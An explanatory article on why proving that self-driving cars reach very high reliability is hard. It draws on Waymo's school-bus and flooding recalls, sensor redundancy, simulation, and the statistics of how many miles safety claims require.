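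To decide which risks are reasonable, Mobileye separates errors of perception from errors of judgement. If the system does not detect a car ahead, everyone can agree that it has failed. The company tries to make such failures as rare as possible, partly by using separate camera and radar-lidar systems. Errors of judgement are harder to identify. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest speed is a crawl, since a child on an electric bike might shoot out at any moment. But human drivers accept some risk and go faster, because crawling would block traffic.

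Mobileye's answer is a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under these rules, regulators and industry agree on what a driver may reasonably assume about other road users. The car then plans for the worst behaviour within those assumptions and keeps enough distance to cope with it. Mobileye claims to have proved that a car following the rules will never cause a crash through its own decisions. The proof does not cover perception errors, and it depends on the agreed assumptions. If those assumptions exclude a child running out at full speed, the car may hit that child while obeying every rule.

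Who chooses the assumptions therefore matters a great deal. On its methodology page, the company asks regulators to define reasonable risk. The 2024 requirement is that the provider be transparent about its own definition, so outsiders can object, but the provider still chooses the definition. Koopman and Widen's test is whether the same conduct would count as negligence in a human driver, which would give that decision to courts and legislators.

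### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys offer some evidence on what the public would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Some rated the risks of human-driven traffic and the rest rated those of self-driving traffic. Each person marked how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable.

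Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers. For deaths, the cars had to be 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4, and for property damage, 3.5 in both countries.

Interviewers found participants in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, so the samples may not represent either country. People also accept much more risk in practice than they said they would. Half of the South Koreans said they would accept human driving only if the risk of death were about an eighth of the actual risk, yet South Koreans continue to use the roads. The ratio between the two groups' answers is probably more reliable, since both groups were equally likely to give unrealistic answers.

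Distrust seems to account for much of the gap. In a further experiment, the researchers asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and told them that both were as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference. People may therefore ask for a smaller multiple of human safety as they gain experience with the cars, or a larger one after a scandal.

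The table converts the proposed thresholds into American deaths per mile, taking the 2025 rate as the starting point.

| Threshold | Compared with the average driver | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, 2025 | the same | 1.10 |
| RAND's early release | 10% fewer deaths | 0.99 |
| Surveys in China and South Korea | 4 to 5 times as safe | 0.22–0.28 |
| RAND's strictest policy | 90% fewer deaths | 0.11 |
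| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at 30 miles an hour | about 330 times as safe | 0.0033 |
| Careful and competent driver (UK) | better, by an unstated amount | – |

A car four times as safe as the average driver has 75% fewer deaths, the improvement RAND's middle policy requires before release. The people surveyed were in effect asking for the kind of delay that Kalra and Groves warned against.

British evidence is less numerical. The Department for Transport commissioned six public workshops in three places and found moderate support for the careful and competent standard. Support was stronger once participants understood that the standard meant better-than-average driving. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than crash statistics. A company with an excellent crash rate may therefore lose public support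 over a single failure that looks careless.

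## Why is each further nine so hard to reach?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls improving self-driving reliability a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." By his rough count, his team gained two or three nines in five years.

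A car with few nines can still seem finished. Karpathy had a flawless ride in a Waymo around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the product was close. A car that fails once every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile ride without a failure about 90% of the time, so a passenger can't tell from one good ride whether the car fails that often or only once in a million miles. Those failure rates are four nines apart, and at Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, improving from one to the other would take seven to ten years.

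Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's observation, not a measured law. He did not define a failure, a unit of driving or a unit of work. To test the rule, an outsider would need a failure rate that a company had measured in the same way for years, along with the engineering effort behind each improvement, and no operator appears to publish both. Even if the rule is right and each nine takes the same amount of work, each one prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. Going from one nine to two prevents nine failures in every 100 tries, while going from five to six prevents nine in every million, so each failure prevented in the later step takes 10,000 times as much work.

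### The long tail

The usual explanation for the slow progress is the long tail: the very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to dominate the remaining failures. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Rank every type of situation by how common it is, and suppose that type k comes up once every 10k² miles. The commonest type then comes up every 10 miles, the second every 40 and the tenth every 1,000. A new system fails at every type until engineers fix that type for good. Once they have fixed the K commonest types, the remaining failures per mile are

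Σ 1/(10k²), summed over all k > K, which is roughly 1/(10K)

| Types fixed | Miles between failures | Nines per mile | The next type comes up once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.8 | 10 miles |
| 10 | 105 | 2 | 1,210 miles |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3 | 102,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 10 million miles |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 1 billion miles |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 6 | 100 billion miles |

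Fixing the most common type of failure removes 61% of all failures, and fixing the ten most common types removes 94%. The next 90 fixes remove another 5%, and the 900 after those remove about 0.5%.

In this model, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, far more than under Karpathy's rule. His rule would hold if the frequencies fell faster. If each type were half as common as the one before, every fix would halve the remaining failures, and any nine would take three or four fixes. His rule could also hold if later fixes each dealt with more types. The model assumes that engineers must fix each type separately, but a neural network trained on a thousand sets of roadworks may handle a layout it has never seen.

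In the interview, Patel suggested that much of the past decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large AI models already have, so a car could understand somebody waving traffic down the road without special training. Karpathy agreed that the newer models generalise better, but said they still had many gaps and that he did not know how much they provided without further work.

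Engineers also have to find a rare situation before they can fix how the car handles it. If a situation comes up once every ten million miles, a fleet must drive about 63 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least three times. At 200 miles per car per day, a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's, needs 79 days. A fleet of 100, about the size of Zoox's, needs more than eight years, and a single car would need about 860. Somebody must then notice what happened, which is harder if no harm resulted.

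The wait is longer for situations that arise only in certain places. Waymo can learn about driving in snow only from its cars in snowy cities, and it has just dozens of cars in Denver. The L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company was still testing its cars in winter conditions in late November, two months after it opened in Denver.

A new city or season can also undo earlier progress, because it changes how common each situation is. If 1% of a fleet's miles are now in conditions where its cars fail 1,000 times as often, the overall failure rate rises about elevenfold. The fleet loses a nine even though its software hasn't changed.

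### Passing school buses

Traffic rules can change from one minute to the next. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, or a road worker may turn a sign from "slow" to "stop". An ADS has to recognise the signal, judge whether it carries authority and work out which vehicles it applies to. American school buses create this problem every school day. When a bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop arm, the traffic behind it must stop and wait, and oncoming traffic must do the same on an undivided road.

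In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too soon. The company explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The automated driving system had long included features to stop it from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not previously caused this behaviour. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

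Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a stopped school bus. Media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The company knew of 12 citations for passing buses in this way, and no collisions.

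A single software release put the same fault in more than 3,000 Waymo cars. Shared software also let Waymo send the fix to all of them within 12 days.

Faults introduced by new releases can limit how many nines a fleet reaches. Suppose each release halves the existing failure rate but adds new failures at a rate of one per million miles. The total will settle at two per million miles, or 5.7 nines, however many releases follow. To reach six nines, the company must also introduce fewer faults with each release. Because any release may add faults, it is also unclear how much the miles driven on an older release reveal about the current one.

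Waymo's November software update did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but the cars in later incidents cannot have been. On 19 December, a Waymo in Austin slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). By then, the district's bus cameras had recorded at least 22 passes that school year, seven of them with children in view.

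A case on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus. The car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

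Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did better than human drivers. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the 12 citations within a seven-week period come to roughly one per 1,200 to 5,300 encounters, or between three and four nines. The true reliability was probably lower, because police do not cite every illegal pass and the fleet had fewer encounters in the autumn than in January.

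The violations continued into spring, with another pass in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

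Waymo began installing a fix for one clear cause about six weeks after the first known case, but violations continued for at least four months after the last car received it. This suggests that even a single type of situation can have a long tail of variations, with different streets, bus lights and points of view. The case does not test Karpathy's rule, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many encounters there were before and after the fix, and therefore how many nines the fix added.

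### Driving into flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a flood swept away an empty Waymo in San Antonio. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's recall in May covered 3,791 vehicles and all of their driverless software since March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years before the accident.

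That same day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. These limits kept cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how a car behaved once it reached floodwater. In May the company was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA (2026) asked it to file an amended report describing one.

Weather restrictions only help if the company knows about a flood before its cars reach it. Later in May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash-flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, got stuck in water three times. The second time, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half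 hours. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what its cars would do if a burst water main flooded a road, a case in which no weather forecast would help.

That month Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and four Texas cities because of flooding. By October it had said the problem was fixed. Then on 18 November downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The mayor said that at least five Waymos had stopped in flooded streets, and the company suspended service throughout the Bay Area.

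It is unclear whether these cars drove into water they should have avoided or stopped because the software kept them from going on. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If the software stopped them, Waymo may have replaced a dangerous failure with one that blocks the road, which would be safer for passengers but could hold up an ambulance.

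Both kinds of failure are hard to avoid at once because cameras and lidar mainly detect the water's surface, while the danger depends on its depth. Software that treats every sheet of water as deep will make cars block junctions in ordinary rain, but if it treats most of them as shallow, a car will eventually drive into a flood. Waymo avoided the choice before the next storms by suspending Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, the L.A. Times reports.

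### Two sensor systems in one car

Aircraft designers achieve very low failure rates partly by installing two or more of each critical component. Mobileye applies this idea to perception by using separate camera and radar-lidar systems. Each is meant to be good enough to drive with on its own, so the car misses an object only if both systems fail to detect it.

Suppose each system fails in one hour out of every 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

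10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one hour in 100 million. Two systems with four nines per hour would together have eight. The real figure could be even better, because two failures in the same hour may be minutes apart, and the car is only blind if they overlap.

But this multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If just 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, the car will lose both about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if the failures were independent. To keep shared causes from adding more double failures than coincidence does, they must account for no more than one in 10,000 of each system's failures. This is very hard to establish, because a developer would have to observe tens of thousands of failures to measure so small a share.

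Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. Low sun can dazzle every camera on a car, so extra cameras would add little, but radar still works. Heavy rain, however, degrades both cameras and lidar. Two systems with different sensors can also share gaps in their training data. If neither system's training data includes an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one.

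The developer must also decide what the car does when the systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real ones but also brakes for both systems' false alarms. If it waits for them to agree, it loses most of the protection of having two systems.

A second perception system also doesn't help when the planning is wrong. The San Antonio car had detected the water, and the cars covered by the school-bus recall had slowed or stopped for the buses. A second set of sensors would have confirmed what the first had detected, and the cars would still have driven on. A third recall addressed cars that sometimes entered freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software prioritized avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

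A remote human is a different kind of backup that can catch errors of judgement. In the January case in Austin, however, the car was correctly waiting until the agent's wrong answer made it go. A safer rule for school buses would be to let the car proceed only if the software and the agent both find that the signals are off, though some cars would then wait behind buses that had finished loading. Even then the two checks wouldn't be fully independent, because the software sends the agent the hardest scenes, which may also be hard for a person to judge through the car's cameras.

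Redundancy inside a car also doesn't protect against problems that affect many cars at once, such as a faulty software release or the December 2025 power cut that left Waymos blocking San Francisco junctions.

### Simulating and staging rare cases

Developers don't have to wait for every rare situation to happen on the road. In simulation they can take a recorded drive, make a pedestrian step out half a second earlier or park a lorry across the lane, and run new software through thousands of versions overnight. The value of this is easiest to see by splitting the failure rate for one situation into two parts:

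failures per mile = encounters per mile × chance of failing in an encounter

Simulation can quickly estimate how often the software fails once a rare situation arises. Suppose a situation comes up once every ten million miles, and the software fails in 50 of 10,000 simulated versions, or 0.5%. On the road, that situation would cause one failure every two billion miles. A fleet would have to drive about 100 billion miles to see 50 such failures, while simulation can produce them overnight.

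Engineers still need data from real roads to measure how often a situation comes up. They also can't simulate a situation until they have thought of it or met it. They can easily miss one like the school-bus fault, which arose from a combination of old features and new predictions. Running every release through a large library of stopped-bus scenes might well have exposed the fault, but only if the simulated bus and traffic moved in ways that triggered the false prediction. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the November fix before installing it, but didn't describe the tests, and its cars continued to pass stopped buses after the fix.

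Developers can also deliberately collect the cases they lack. By January 2026 Waymo had worked with the Austin school district to gather data on buses' light patterns in various conditions, which would have taken much longer through chance encounters. The company said that its performance had improved materially since the software update, and its cars have had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and Waymo also made other software changes. A count of passes per thousand encounters, before and after the data collection, would be much better evidence.

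Flooding is harder to stage than an encounter with a school bus, which a company can borrow for an afternoon. No company can arrange a storm like the one that gave San Francisco its wettest 18 November in more than a century. It could flood a test track to train its software to recognize different depths, and use simulation to vary the light, the traffic and the speed of approach. But engineers choose the depth of a simulated flood, so they still need measurements from real storms to find out how often water on a real street is too deep to cross, and whether the software can detect this. Those measurements are hard to collect because the safest course during such a storm is to keep the cars off the road.

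## How many miles would prove the claim?

Even if engineers made the car handle enough rare situations to reach six nines, someone would still have to prove it. A car that has never crashed may only have been lucky, so the tester needs to know how often a car that falls short of six nines would also get through the test without a crash.

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of r failures per mile, and a failure in one mile doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. The number of failures in M miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. Its average is rM, and the chance of no failures at all is

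P(0) = e^(−rM)

To reach the customary 95% confidence, the tester picks the worst acceptable rate and drives until a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rM) = 0.05, so rM = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/M

If a fleet drives M miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/M. To show fewer than one failure per million miles, it needs 3 million miles without a failure. To show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013, it needs 275 million miles without a death, a figure from *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. If Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles really had no incidents, they would show only that the cars have fewer than one incident per 127,000 miles, a limit about four times the national rate of police-reported crashes.

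"95% confidence" means that a car with an unacceptable death rate would pass the test no more than one time in 20, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. The test also rejects most good cars. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car would have to be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. Requiring zero deaths controls what Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the consumer's risk (the chance of passing a bad product), but not the producer's risk (the chance of failing a good one).

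The tester can allow one death, but the test then takes 435 million miles. The tester has to choose that rule in advance, because a company that extends the test after each failure gets extra chances to pass by luck.

### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

A large fleet will eventually have deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also ask how many miles it would take to measure the death rate itself. If a fleet has x deaths, chance typically moves that number up or down by about √x, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√x. Estimating the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before it had that many.

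They then ask how far a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to prove it. Some sources quote their answer as 5 billion miles and others as 11 billion. Both figures are in the report, but they give the safer fleet different chances of passing. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet would average 43. To pass, the fleet must cause no more than about 43 deaths, which is its own average, so it has only an even chance. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The larger figure is the better guide for planning a test, since few companies would spend decades on a test they had only an even chance of passing.

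| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, with a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

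Small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. If the fleet improves on the human rate H by a fraction A, the required distance is proportional to (1 − A)/(A²H). Because of the A² term, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles. By this formula, a 50% improvement takes about 1.1 billion miles to prove and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. The 10% margin that RAND later proposed for early release would take about 51 billion.

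The formula fails for very large improvements. For a car 90% safer than human drivers, it gives 70 million miles, but human drivers would average less than one death over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. An exact Poisson calculation gives 435 million miles with at most one death, and a car that much safer would pass this test 92% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover the first distance in 11 months and the second in 39 years. It could show a 20% reduction in injuries within seven months. With larger fleets, the report's pessimism therefore no longer holds for injuries and crashes, but it still holds for modest reductions in deaths.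 The benchmark would also change during a test lasting decades. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### The impossibility argument of 1993

Software engineers had met the same problem in aircraft. Regulators wanted the most critical systems in airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so a single copy would have to run for more than a million years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years.

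Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which six bug fixes cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. By their estimate, if that trend continued to the aviation target, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

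Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

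t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must either watch a billion first or already have strong reasons to trust the system.

The argument applies to some targets for driverless cars but not to others. At 30 miles an hour, human drivers cause about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas robotaxi companies run thousands of cars. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

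Mobileye's old target of one death per billion hours, however, is still impractical to prove by driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that it would take 30 billion miles, but a car that just missed the target would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a death. Reaching 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles without a death, or about 300 years of driving for the fleet of 4,000.

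### Starting from a justified belief

Most assessors start with some evidence, which may include design reviews, simulation results and the records of similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to take this evidence into account without exaggerating it.

In their main example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor has no view about the other 10%. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would spread that 10% over the possible failure rates along some convenient curve, and with few or no deaths in the data, the choice of curve could decide the result. The conservative method considers every way of spreading it and keeps the one that gives the lowest final confidence. If the car has had no deaths,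 the worst case puts the whole 10% on a rate just above the human one. A car like that isn't safe enough, but it is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record. After M clean miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is approximately

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−HM))

where H is the human death rate. This reaches 95% when HM is about 0.75, which gives 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

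Most of the final confidence, however, comes from the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as they are, so the 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. If the assessor starts out 10% sure, the method requires 476 million miles, more than the ordinary test.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could rest on a separate safety system that brings the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. Such a system could handle a dead sensor, but it would help less with the school-bus violations, because a system that can recognize a bus loading children is no longer simple.

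A death also raises the mileage requirement much more under the conservative method than under the ordinary test. After a death, the worst case for the conservative method is that a good car would be almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death strongly suggests that the car isn't one of the good ones. By the paper's formula, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the ordinary test that allows one death. A company would have to be very sure of its car to choose the conservative method.

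### Counting more frequent events

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the more important measure, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from becoming fatal. Based on his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles without a crash would be enough to show that they match human drivers.

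This shortcut assumes that a driverless car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. The 2013 figures show about 71 reported injuries for every death. A driverless car might avoid most low-speed collisions but, on rare occasions, still enter a freeway construction zone at full speed. Its injury rate would then improve much more than its death rate. Bishop's argument also applies only to people inside the car, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Injury crashes are still the best early evidence, particularly if the company reports severe ones separately.

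Near misses are more frequent still. In testing, developers often count disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Zheng and colleagues use the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability, and plan their tests with two years of Californian data, mainly from Waymo. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict crashes in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call using disengagements to measure safety potentially dangerous, because it rewards companies for reducing takeovers rather than crashes. As safety drivers come to trust the car, they may also take over less often, which improves the figure but makes the car more dangerous. Developers can still use disengagements to find faults and plan tests,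 but a fall in their number is weak evidence that fewer people will die.

### Simulated miles and separately tested parts

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles can't reveal a failure that the simulator leaves out, so for that failure the M in the 3/M rule counts only real miles. If simulated miles counted in full, 10 billion without a death would be many times what the comparison with human drivers requires.

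Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator against real crash rates validates it only for the software version used in the check. They imagine a new version that, once in 100 million times, makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. A simulator can predict the old version's crash rate almost perfectly without including people's reaction to that manoeuvre. They conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. Simulation may be more useful as support for the starting belief in a conservative Bayesian analysis, where the assessor can give it limited weight.

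Another way to save miles is to test parts of the system separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that they can validate perception against their billion-hour target with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The saving comes from multiplying the error rates of two independent perception systems. If each runs for 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the chance that both fail in the same hour is below

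(3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

which just meets the target.

The saving disappears if someone has to prove the independence by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the pair was 1,000 times more reliable than it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, different people wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another.

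Planning is even harder to test on recordings, because other road users react to what the car does. A recorded cyclist won't swerve if the new software pulls out too early.

### New software and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies keep updating their software and expanding into new places. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that changing a single line of planning code resets the mile count to zero, because nobody can know whether the change has added a new kind of failure. If a fleet of 4,000 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even a month without deaths would show only that the death rate was below one per 8 million miles, a limit 11 times the human rate in 2025. Under this rule, a company that kept improving its cars could never prove that they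 were as safe as human drivers.

Counting every mile driven on earlier software in full is also a mistake, because an update can make the cars worse. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse at waiting for school buses, and the miles driven before it did not predict this. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix was sound. They also saw no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

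Zhao and colleagues' method allows old miles to count in part. They return to the assessor with the 90% starting belief and suppose that the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. How far it must drive in a second city, again without a death, depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car:

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further clean miles needed |
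|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new city is no worse than the old one, the car still needs more than a quarter as many miles as the original test. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than it did in the first city, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief about the car's safety, only the weaker belief that the new city is no worse.

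Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the first city can increase the number needed in the second. A very long clean record may mean that the car is excellent, or that the first city is unusually easy for it. A cautious assessor has to allow for the second possibility, so even a very large number of clean miles in Phoenix is weak evidence about how the car will handle snow in Denver.

A company can make a stronger case for counting miles driven on earlier software if a separate safety system catches most of the driving software's mistakes and doesn't change between releases. In that case, Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation, but they warn that new driving software makes new mistakes, which the safety system may not catch as well.

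The company can also watch for common failures after each update. If a fleet of 4,000 cars crashed at the human rate RAND used, it would have about 11 reported crashes a week, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out within two weeks. Crash counts would not reveal a release that made the cars slightly more likely to kill someone in a situation that arises once in 50 million miles.

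### Why the proof has to come from deployment

Even with these methods, a company needs a great deal of real driving. It can do some of that driving with safety drivers, but they prevent some of the crashes that the test is meant to count. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened, though the result then again depends on a simulator. A company can get direct evidence that driverless cars are safe enough to deploy only by putting them on the road, so it has to deploy them before it has that evidence.

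Littlewood and Strigini thought that a team could build an extremely reliable system and not know it was that reliable until after "a very great deal of operational use". Kalra and Paddock also doubt that anyone can establish the safety of autonomous cars before the public uses them. They recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations that officials revise as results come in.

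The risk in gathering the evidence depends on how dangerous the cars are. Over 275 million miles, cars as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average, no more than the drivers they replaced would have. Cars ten times as dangerous would kill someone about every 9 million miles, so a regulator monitoring the test would probably have reason to stop it long before it was over.

Expanding in stages limits how many people face the risk while evidence builds up, but the company still takes a chance at each stage. Suppose a company with no deaths so far doubles its total mileage at every stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows nothing else about the cars should expect an even chance of the first death in the next stage, no matter how many stages have passed without one.

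## What do the crash records show so far?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, enough to answer part of the question. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison ignores fault, so if a drunk driver runs into a Waymo at a red light and somebody is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo.

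| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo in nines | Humans in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Waymo therefore has just over six nines per mile for injury crashes. The 82% reduction is worth only three-quarters of a nine.

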